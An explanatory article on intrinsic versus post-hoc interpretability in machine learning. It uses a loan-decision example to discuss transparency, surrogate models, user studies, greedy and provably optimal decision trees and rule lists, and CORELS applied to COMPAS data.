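# Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability in machine learning

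## Background: two ways to understand a trained model

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a trained model does and why. Researchers usually divide the methods for achieving it into two kinds. A model is intrinsically interpretable if a person can understand it by reading it. Post-hoc methods explain a trained model without changing it. Both ideas developed mainly in work on supervised learning, as did most of the vocabulary.

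### Supervised learning and black boxes

Supervised learning is learning from examples labelled with the right answer. Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on small loans and has records of several thousand past loans. Each record contains the applicant's features, which are income, debt and number of late payments. It also has a label giving the decision that was right in hindsight, which is "approve" if the applicant repaid the loan and "refuse" if not. A training algorithm uses these records to produce a model, which is a function $f$ that takes a new applicant's features $x$ and returns an output, approve or refuse.

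To test the model, the bank runs it on records kept out of training. If the output is right for 900 of 1,000 such records, the test accuracy is 90 percent. Real credit scoring is similar. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American scoring company FICO trains credit models on features such as debt ratio and number of late payments. FICO uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason.

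Test accuracy measures how often a model is right, but a model can be right for a bad reason. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will still do well on test pictures from the same collection. Lipton concludes from cases like this that people who ask for an interpretation as well as an accuracy score must want something the score leaves out, since computing the score takes only the model's outputs and the right answers.

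A black box is a model that people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. A deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, is usually a black box because of its complexity. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin cites evidence that the formula is not complicated.

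If a complicated model is open to inspection, an analyst at least knows which variables go in and can try to take the function apart. With a secret model, the analyst may not even be able to run test cases. Some models are black boxes in both senses. Rudin suggests that companies have a commercial incentive to complicate the formulas they want to protect, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very sparse one. Publishing such a model would end the secrecy but not reduce the complexity, which is the subject of most interpretability research.

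### Intrinsic and post-hoc

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions of the two approaches. Intrinsic interpretability means directly building models that people can understand, such as small decision trees. Post-hoc interpretability means creating an additional model to explain an existing one.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to an output. The first question in the bank's tree might be whether the applicant has more than two late payments. If so, the bank refuses the application. If not, the second question is whether the applicant's debt exceeds half a year's income. The bank refuses the application if it does and approves it otherwise. This model needs no separate explanation because the two questions and the outcomes they lead to are the whole of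 $f$. If the bank tells an applicant that three late payments led to the refusal, that is the actual reason.

Suppose the bank instead trains a large neural network because it scores better on the test records. An analyst can run the network on many applications, record its outputs, and train a small tree, called a surrogate model, to reproduce them. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, define the tree's fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which it and the network give the same classification. A surrogate can have high fidelity but low accuracy if it closely imitates a network that is often wrong.

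The surrogate might even be identical to the tree that decides the loans in the first case, with the same two questions. But in the second case the network decides the loans, and the surrogate is a claim about the network that may be false. At 95 percent fidelity, the surrogate's output differs from the network's for one applicant in twenty. Even when the outputs match, the network may have computed its output differently.

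Some writers define "post-hoc" more broadly than others. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, require a second model, as Milani and colleagues do. Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, includes any interpretability method that an analyst applies after training. One of his examples is permutation feature importance, in which the analyst shuffles the values of one feature, such as debt, among the applicants and measures how much the model's error grows. This method explains a trained model without using a second one, so the wider definition fits practice better.

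"Inherently interpretable" and "interpretable by design" mean the same as "intrinsically interpretable". *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) includes a table of published definitions, one of which uses "ante-hoc" instead of "intrinsic". The use of "interpretable" and "explainable" is less settled. Du and colleagues use the two words interchangeably, while Rudin keeps "explainable" for building a second model to account for a black box.

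### Two other distinctions

A global explanation covers the model as a whole, and a local explanation covers one output. The bank's regulator will probably want a global explanation, and a refused applicant a local one. Du and colleagues say that global understanding helps people trust a model, while local understanding helps them trust a prediction.

Both intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single prediction. A reader can take in the bank's whole tree or follow one applicant's path through it. An analyst can build a surrogate for the whole network or compute a feature attribution, which is how much income, debt and late payments each contributed to one refusal. A model can also be readable locally but barely readable globally. Rudin describes a rule for refusing loans that consists of hundreds of alternative conditions, such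 as a short credit history together with one bad past trade. The full rule would run to pages, but any one condition is enough for a refusal, so the bank can show a refused applicant the single condition that applied as a true and sufficient reason.

The other distinction is how much access to the model a method needs. A model-agnostic method, such as permutation importance, uses only inputs and outputs, so the bank could replace its network with another kind of model and keep using the same method. A model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model, for instance by finding the images that most strongly activate a particular neuron in a network.

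Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this distinction usually coincides with the main one, because intrinsic models are model-specific and post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic. Work on the neurons of a trained network is an exception. It is both post-hoc and model-specific, and Molnar puts such methods in a separate branch. Puiutta and Veith also note that post-hoc methods can be applied to a model that is already interpretable, whereas analyzing a finished network cannot make it intrinsically interpretable. An analyst could, for example, compute permutation importance for the two-question tree.

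### How the division arose

Early AI systems drew logical inferences from explicit rules. Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that these systems could provide a trace of their inference steps, which became the basis for explanations. Neural networks offered nothing comparable. Researchers began to extract rules from trained networks in the late 1980s, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023). By 1995 there were enough techniques to need a classification, which Andrews, Diederich and Tickle provided in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). They warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

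The best-known part of their scheme sorts the techniques by how much they use the network's internal structure. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes three categories: decompositional techniques extract rules for each hidden and output unit, pedagogical techniques treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its behaviour, and eclectic techniques combine the two approaches. This is nearly the same as the modern distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods. The scheme does not include the modern division between intrinsic and post-hoc methods because every technique in the survey started from an already trained network.

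Readable models did appear in this literature as competitors. Craven and Shavlik developed an algorithm called TREPAN, which queries a trained network and uses its outputs to build a decision tree of at most 15 questions. On a heart-disease data set of 303 examples, the network had a test accuracy of 84.5 percent. The TREPAN tree reached 81.8 percent and agreed with the network on 94.1 percent of the test examples. A standard algorithm that learned its tree directly from the data reached 71.0 percent. The TREPAN tree therefore described the network well and was also more accurate than the standard algorithm's tree. It could serve either as an explanation of the network or as a replacement for it.

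Lipton put the division into roughly its present form in 2016. Lipton objected that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and sorted the possible meanings into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and can apply to the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm. Post-hoc explanation concerns what other information people can get from the model, including verbal explanations, visualisations and comparisons with similar cases. This information may be useful even if it doesn't reveal how the model works. Lipton compares this to the way people explain their decisions in words, although nobody can inspect the brain processes that produced those decisions, and deciding and explaining may be separate processes.

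In the 2016 version of the essay, Lipton warned that the division is useful for organising the subject but "is not absolute". For example, some post-hoc techniques are meant to show what a model's parameters signify, and understanding the parameters is part of transparency. The 2018 version keeps the two questions but omits this warning from the passage that introduces them. Both versions focus mainly on supervised learning. Lipton was interested in the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, and the 2016 version leaves out reinforcement learning because a broader scope seemed likely to blur the concepts.

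DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, included both approaches in its explainable AI programme, which started in May 2017 and ran for four years. Gunning and Aha list three strategies. "Interpretable models" are techniques that learn more structured or causal models, which is the intrinsic approach. "Model induction" is the post-hoc approach, which infers an approximate, explainable model from experiments on any model treated as a black box. "Deep explanation" modifies deep learning so that networks learn more explainable features or include a way to generate explanations, and it does not clearly fit either approach. DARPA had its teams work on supervised learning, to classify events in multimedia data for intelligence analysts, and on reinforcement learning, to learn decision policies for autonomous systems. Milani and colleagues trace much of the later interest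 in explaining reinforcement learning to the programme.

Rudin then argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models instead. The two kinds of interpretability have since been competing approaches as well as categories.

Current textbooks and surveys keep the division and apply it unevenly. Du and colleagues name linear models among the intrinsic kind, yet they discuss the reading of a linear model's weights under post-hoc explanation. They define post-hoc methods as those that create a second model, yet they file decision trees that imitate a neural network under intrinsic models, where Milani and colleagues would call the same trees post-hoc. Molnar ends the chapter by conceding that the lines are blurry. One of the examples there is a linear regression, the standard case of a model that people can read. To explain a prediction,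 multiply each feature value $x_j$ by its coefficient $\beta_j$ and subtract the average of that product over the data:

$$\beta_j x_j - \beta_j \bar{x}_j$$

The results are Shapley values, a form of feature attribution that textbooks normally list as post-hoc and model-agnostic, so in this case reading the model and explaining it afterwards are the same calculation.

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) apply this division to language models and propose a firmer test for it. They call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. The bank's tree passes this test because editing one of its questions changes who gets a loan, whereas editing the surrogate changes only the explanation.

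### Decisions in sequence

A loan model gives one output for one input, but an agent that drives a car makes many decisions, each of which affects the situation in which it makes the next. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a numerical reward $r_t$, and arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$. The resulting sequence is a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots)$. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, so the policy corresponds to $f$ in the loan example. In the Mountain Car problem, an illustration in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the state is the car's position and velocity, the actions are forward thrust, reverse thrust and no thrust, and the reward is −1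 at every step until the car reaches its goal.

The Q-value of an action is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Mountain Car has no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the Q-value is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. If forward thrust has a Q-value of −40 in some state and reverse thrust has −55, choosing forward thrust gets the agent to the goal 15 steps sooner on average.

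## What makes a model interpretable in itself

Anyone can understand the bank's two-question tree by reading it. Other trees have thousands of questions, so not every tree is readable. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person must be able to take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is limited enough to keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude.

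A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has a meaning that a person can grasp. For example, a question in a medical decision tree might pick out patients with high blood pressure, and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the association between a feature and the label. A model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed is not decomposable. Even a weight that seems easy to interpret can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Without those features, vaccination may appear to raise the risk of flu because vulnerable people are more likely to be vaccinated.

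Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, we understand how the error varies with the weights, and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Nobody can prove this for deep networks. But knowing that training converges does not help rejected applicants understand why they were rejected.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, use this third term differently. They call a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Taken literally, that would include any neural network with public weights, so Lipton's definition is more useful. They also give each family of models one main kind of transparency: trees are simulatable, linear and additive models are decomposable, and nearest neighbours are algorithmically transparent, though these labels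 do not fit large models well.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the bank has records of 6,000 past loans and considers four models.

| Model | Parts to read | Work for one output | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 10,000 leaves | 9,999 questions | 14 questions | One path, but not the whole | Yes | Partly |
| Linear model with 5,000 engineered features | 5,000 weights | 5,000 multiplications and a sum | No | No | Yes |
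| Nearest neighbours with 3 features | 6,000 stored loans | 6,000 distances and a vote | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forest of 500 trees with 3 questions each | 1,500 questions | 1,000 questions and a vote | No | Each tree, but not the vote | Partly |

A leaf is an end point of a tree, where the questions stop and the tree gives its output. Each extra level of questions can double the number of leaves, so 14 questions are enough to reach any of $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ leaves. A very large tree can therefore have short paths, which is why Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one for the total size of the model and one for the computation behind a single output. A clerk can explain one refusal from the large tree in a minute or two, but a regulator who wants to know whether a higher income can ever turn an approval into a refusal has to compare leaves all over the tree. The training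 algorithm gets only "partly" in the table because the usual one, which chooses one question at a time, is simple but does not guarantee the best tree.

In a dense linear model, size and path length are the same because every weight enters every output. With about 5,000 weights, calculating one loan decision by hand would take nearly 14 hours at ten seconds per multiplication. The weights are also hard to interpret if the features are quantities like the logarithm of the applicant's debt divided by the average income in the neighbourhood. Yet linear models are the ones whose training people understand best. If there are more records than features and no feature is a weighted sum of the others, least squares has exactly one solution. Lipton points out that linear models often need engineered features to match deep networks, which work on raw or lightly processed ones. Choosing between the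 two can therefore mean giving up either decomposability or algorithmic transparency.

A nearest-neighbour model is trained only by storing past loans, so training has nothing to converge. To judge a new application, the model finds the few loans that most resemble it and goes with the majority outcome. The bank can show a refused applicant the five nearest cases, four of which ended in default, but the applicant would have to calculate all 6,000 distances to check that these are the nearest. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) argues that showing the neighbours is impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features, since nobody can tell which of them matter. The paper proposes computing a smallest set of features that guarantees the output, or the smallest change that would reverse it. These are extra explanations for a model that Billa and colleagues count as intrinsically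 interpretable.

A random forest trains many trees on different random samples of the data and combines their votes. A reader can follow any one of the small trees, but no single tree decides the outcome. If the forest rejects a loan applicant by 260 votes to 240, there are 260 paths that lead to refusal and 240 that lead to approval. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies how much computation it takes to explain such combinations of models. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the task is intractable even if every model in the combination has a small fixed size. It becomes efficient if the combination contains only a small number of decision trees, but not if it contains only a small number of linear models. These results are about computers, but a person working by hand is unlikely to do better.

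### Whether a family of models can be interpretable

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with three inputs, three hidden units and one output has only 12 weights and 4 constants, so a person could calculate its output by hand in a few minutes. Just reading the 9,999 questions of the large tree would take far longer.

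This comparison accounts for simulatability but leaves out decomposability. The small network's hidden units may not represent anything a loan officer would recognise, while every question in the large tree makes sense. The argument therefore shows that a model's family alone does not determine how interpretable it is, but it does not show that the compact network is easier to understand in every respect.

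Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested how well people simulate small models. They recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with the arithmetic laid out step by step. The data were synthetic and had two to five features. Participants first calculated a yes-or-no output for one input, then said what the output would be after a small change to one feature, this time without blanks for redoing the arithmetic. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers analysed the responses of the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

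| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The ranking agrees with the usual view of these models, but the success rates are low. If everyone who could not do the first calculation guessed, only about 54 percent of people worked out the tree's output, 27 percent the logistic regression's and 20 percent the network's. On the original input, the difference between logistic regression and the network could be due to chance. On the changed input, people did no better than chance with the network.

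Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model needs for a given input. In a tree, this count reflects the length of the path, not the tree's total size: a path of five questions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. People took longer when there were more operations, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model type from that of the amount of work. It also did not compare a huge tree with a tiny network, as Lipton's argument does.

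The kind of operation matters as well as the number. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, gave 334 people multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half of the questions tested simulatability, for example by asking for a formula's approximate output. The other half tested decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable changes. The researchers scored each type of formula by multiplying the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and then fitted an equation for the score in percent:

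$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_{o} - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the formula, counting variables, constants and operations, and $n_o$ is the number of operations. The number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines, is $n_{nao}$, and $n_{naoc}$ is the number of times one of these directly encloses another. Adding a constant to a formula makes it two symbols longer and lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine makes it only one symbol longer but lowers the score by 4.1 points, and by another 4.5 if the sine encloses a cosine. The equation accounts for only about half of the variation in scores, but it shows that length alone is a poor measure.

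Rudin argues that interpretability depends on the domain, so it cannot have an all-purpose definition. Interpretable models are usually constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or respect what people know about the domain. The constraint may be that the output never falls as a certain feature rises, that the effects of the features add up, or that the model obeys a law of physics. For tabular data, a common constraint is sparsity, which means using few features. Rudin justifies sparsity on the grounds that people can handle only about seven things at once, but adds that it is not useful in every domain.

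Interpretability in this sense ranges from fully transparent models, where a reader can see how all the variables work together, to models with only a light constraint. For example, the bank could train a large network on the condition that an additional late payment never improves an applicant's chances. Nobody could simulate this network or make sense of its parts, but a regulator would know one useful fact that holds for every applicant.

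Lipton and Rudin disagree less about this than the titles of their papers might suggest. Both deny that interpretability has a single meaning, and both connect it with the limits of human cognition. Lipton denies that whole families of models are interpretable, and Rudin calls only particular models interpretable, those constrained to suit a domain. An unwieldy tree would not qualify just because it is a tree. They differ mainly in their advice. Lipton wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term, and warns against giving up predictive power without a good reason. Rudin wants people to design suitable constraints and build models that satisfy them.

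### Model, reader and task

Whether a model is interpretable depends on the task and the reader as well as on the particular model. The tree with 10,000 leaves is interpretable to a clerk who has to explain one refusal, but not to a regulator who has to check the whole lending policy. The reader matters because a statistician can understand a logistic regression with five features at a glance, while over a third of the participants in the study by Slack and colleagues got its output wrong.

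In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) rank types of model by interpretability but warn that the ranking is subjective, since users decide what they can interpret. They place ensembles of decision trees among the more interpretable models, although *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* notes that people often treat such ensembles as black boxes. Gambhir and colleagues rank Newton's law of gravity near the top. A physicist can tell from its form that closed orbits are possible whatever the strength of gravity, but someone who knows no physics could use the law to compute the force between two bodies without noticing this.

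Even on this view, the term excludes some models, because no expert can keep 9,999 questions in mind. That is one answer to the objection that the term is empty because almost any model might be interpretable to some expert for some purpose. Another is that one requirement of intrinsic interpretability does not depend on the reader: what people read must be the computation that produces the output. The test that Gao and colleagues propose for language models is about this requirement. The bank's surrogate tree fails the requirement for every reader, however easy the tree is to follow. Whether a given reader can use the real computation for a given task is a separate question that requires experiments with people.

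### Experiments on predicting outputs and catching mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its output. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

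In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve new ones. A control group had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none. Showing the weights therefore made the model easier to simulate only when there were few of them.

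Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. They would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its estimate for that apartment was much too high. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same results.

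The other two experiments were designed to find the cause. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the odd apartment. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not measure attention directly.

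The researchers designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Although the weights helped these experts find the model's faults, seeing them made lay people less likely to notice those faults while estimating prices. The experiments tested only lay people, using one kind of model in one domain, so they do not show that transparency generally makes people worse at catching mistakes.

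A later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), found that showing people how a model works had little effect on whether they relied on it or how accurately they predicted. In the study, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. About half saw curves showing how each feature, such as temperature or time of day, contributed to an additive model's output. Among the 180 who had to decide whether to rely on the model, 63.9 percent of those who saw the curves did so, compared with 60.2 percent of those who didn't see them. Across all participants, the average error was 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without.

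Neither difference was statistically significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect on errors this small would take about 1,300 people, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect on use, raising the share who used the model from 51.1 to 73.9 percent.

Results also depend on the question people are asked. In the New York experiments, a model with few features was easier to simulate. But *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports no evidence that the number of features affects how well people recognise the more accurate model.

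The best form for a model may also depend on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a neural network's outputs from a decision tree, a set of weights or both. The trees and weights came from surrogate models, so the study measures how well people can use each form, not whether they understand the network's own computation. Weights helped most with judging wine quality, where the relationships were close to linear, while trees helped most with telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, where the relationships were not. In both cases, people found it harder to work out which change to an input would reverse the output than to predict the output.

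Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found that people had more trouble recalling a tree's rules than reading them, and that their predictions were significantly less accurate from memory. They did not find this with weights. A tree that works well on a loan officer's screen may therefore be a poor choice for someone who has to use it from memory.

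## Small trees, rule lists, point scores and additive models

Algorithms that train readable models have to keep the models small without losing much accuracy. Older algorithms do this with rules of thumb. Some newer ones search for the best model of a given form and can prove that they have found it.

### Growing a tree one question at a time

The classic algorithm for training a decision tree is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It is greedy, meaning it picks the question that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it.

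Suppose 1,800 of the bank's 6,000 past borrowers defaulted. A tree with no questions has one leaf, approves everyone and is wrong 30 percent of the time. To choose the first question, CART tries every feature with every threshold and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. A common measure is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of defaulters in a group. It is 0 if everyone or no one in the group defaulted and 0.5 if half did. For all 6,000 borrowers it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

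| Question | Defaulters among those answering yes | Defaulters among those answering no | Average impurity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two late payments? | 900 of 1,200 | 900 of 4,800 | 0.319 | 20% |
| Debt above half a year's income? | 1,140 of 2,400 | 660 of 3,600 | 0.379 | 30% |

CART chooses the question about late payments because it leaves the groups less mixed. The algorithm doesn't just count errors, because a question can be useful without reducing them. If the tree asked about debt, it would still approve everyone and make as many mistakes as before, since most borrowers in both debt groups repaid. But the question would separate riskier borrowers from safer ones, and later questions could build on that.

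CART then repeats the procedure inside each group and stops when a group is pure or too small to divide. By then the tree usually has too many leaves, some of which fit noise in the data. Finally, CART prunes the branches that reduce the error too little.

A greedy algorithm, which chooses each question without considering later ones, can miss a good tree. Suppose borrowers repay large loans with long terms and small loans with short terms, but default on the other two combinations. If all four combinations are equally common, splitting the borrowers by loan size alone leaves both groups as mixed as before, and so does splitting by term. Using both splits would sort the borrowers perfectly, but neither improves the tree as a first split, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing it.

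Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, object that users of greedy methods cannot tell how far their tree is from the best one. The gap can be large. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, compares two trees for a standard test problem called Monk 2. The tree from CART, a greedy method, has 16 leaves, while the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size has nine.

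### Paying for each leaf

The alternative to greedy growth is to define what makes a tree good and search for the best one. Rudin writes the goal as minimising

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

where the error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong, and the size of a tree is its number of leaves. The number $\lambda$ is the price of a leaf. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worth having only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

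Suppose the best trees with 1, 2, 4 and 16 leaves have errors of 30, 20, 17 and 15 percent on the bank's records.

| Leaves | Error | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | **0.24** |
| 4 | 0.17 | **0.21** | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The optimal tree has four leaves at the lower penalty and two at the higher penalty. The switch happens at $\lambda = 0.015$, because going from two leaves to four reduces error by three percentage points, or 0.015 per added leaf. The most accurate tree is optimal only if $\lambda$ is less than about 0.0017.

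CART's pruning uses the same kind of penalty, but it compares only trees made by cutting branches off the one it has already grown, so it cannot replace a poorly chosen first question.

To choose $\lambda$, the bank can test several values on records kept out of training, which will show whether the larger trees are better on new applicants or have only memorised the old ones. The bank must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a tree that fits on one page.

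### Proving that no better model exists

Finding the tree with the lowest score is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every data set. The main obstacle is the number of candidates, which is enormous even for rule lists. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first rule that applies to a case decides the output. The 122 possible conditions used in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) can form about 5 × 10²⁰ different lists of up to ten rules.

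Their algorithm, CORELS, builds lists one rule at a time and discards beginnings that cannot lead to the best list. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01, each rule counts as one unit of size, and the best list so far scores 0.21. If two opening rules misclassify 19.5 percent of the borrowers, later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because the opening rules have already decided those cases. Every list that begins with these two rules therefore scores at least 0.195 + 0.02 = 0.215, so CORELS can discard all such lists without evaluating them.

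If the two rules misclassify only 18.5 percent, the lower bound is 0.205, and the two-rule list could still be the best. But a third rule would raise the bound by 0.01 to 0.215, so CORELS can discard all the longer lists.

Several other facts narrow the search:

- A rule that decides fewer than 1 percent of the cases cannot be worth its price of 0.01.
- When the same conditions appear in several orders, only the most promising order needs extending.
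- If two borrowers have identical features but different outcomes, every model is wrong about one of them, so CORELS can add such unavoidable errors to the lower bound.

With these bounds, CORELS examined only 28 million beginnings of lists, which took about 36 seconds on a laptop. At the same speed, checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. When Angelino and colleagues switched off the bound for identical cases, the program ran out of memory after more than two hours. With all the bounds in place, it typically found the best list in about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better.

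The proof helps the bank find the cause of a poor result. If a greedy tree has a high training error, either the algorithm missed a better tree or no small tree fits the data. If a provably optimal list has a high training error, the bank knows that it needs longer lists, different conditions or another kind of model. However, the proof covers only the training data and the conditions that the analyst supplied. Proving optimality also takes more time as $\lambda$ falls and longer lists become competitive. On a set of New York police stops, CORELS took 0.6 seconds at $\lambda = 0.04$, 70 seconds at 0.01 and almost 27 minutes at 0.0025.

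Trees are harder still, because both answers to a question can lead to more questions. GOSDT, the algorithm Lin and colleagues developed, uses similar bounds and also reuses solutions to subproblems. Once a question has divided the borrowers, the best way to continue in one group does not depend on the other group. Nor does it depend on the order of the earlier questions, since asking about late payments and then debt isolates the same heavily indebted late payers as asking about debt first. GOSDT therefore identifies each subproblem by the records it contains and solves it only once.

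Numerical features make the search much larger, since every distinct income in the data gives another possible threshold. A common shortcut is to ignore thresholds between borrowers with neighbouring incomes who had the same outcome. Lin and colleagues proved that this can exclude the best tree, using a small data set on which it lowers the highest possible training accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 percent.

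According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the best methods as of 2021 could handle thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes if the penalty on size was high enough. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT by first training a large ensemble of trees and using it to guess which thresholds matter, how deep the tree should be and which errors it cannot avoid. On a rearrest data set and a credit data set, the resulting trees were about as accurate on test data as those from a commercial program for optimal trees, and the search was generally faster. Relying on guesses weakens the guarantee, because a bad one can rule out the best tree. Greedy training is still much quicker, and Billa and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark that models optimised for small size took significantly longer to train than standard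 ones.

### Three rules and a secret score

Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to the records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict whether each person would face a new criminal charge within two years. One of the lists it produced has three rules and a default:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
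3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The second rule predicts yes for a woman of 22 with two prior offences. At 24, with the same record, she would get a prediction of no. The order of rules can matter in a rule list, but all three rules here predict yes, so a reader can treat them as separate grounds for that prediction.

On records kept out of training, lists of this kind were right 66.5 percent of the time. COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, was right 66.0 percent of the time when a score of 5 or more was counted as predicting a new charge. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test set to another, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. Random forests and the other algorithms in the comparison did not do significantly better. Since 46 percent of the people faced a new charge, always predicting no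 new charge would be right about 54 percent of the time. The lists and COMPAS are both a modest improvement on that.

The list needs a person's age, sex and number of prior offences, whereas COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions. Rudin argues that having so many questions makes mistakes likely. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73 percent of 130-question surveys will contain an error, compared with 3 percent of three-question surveys.

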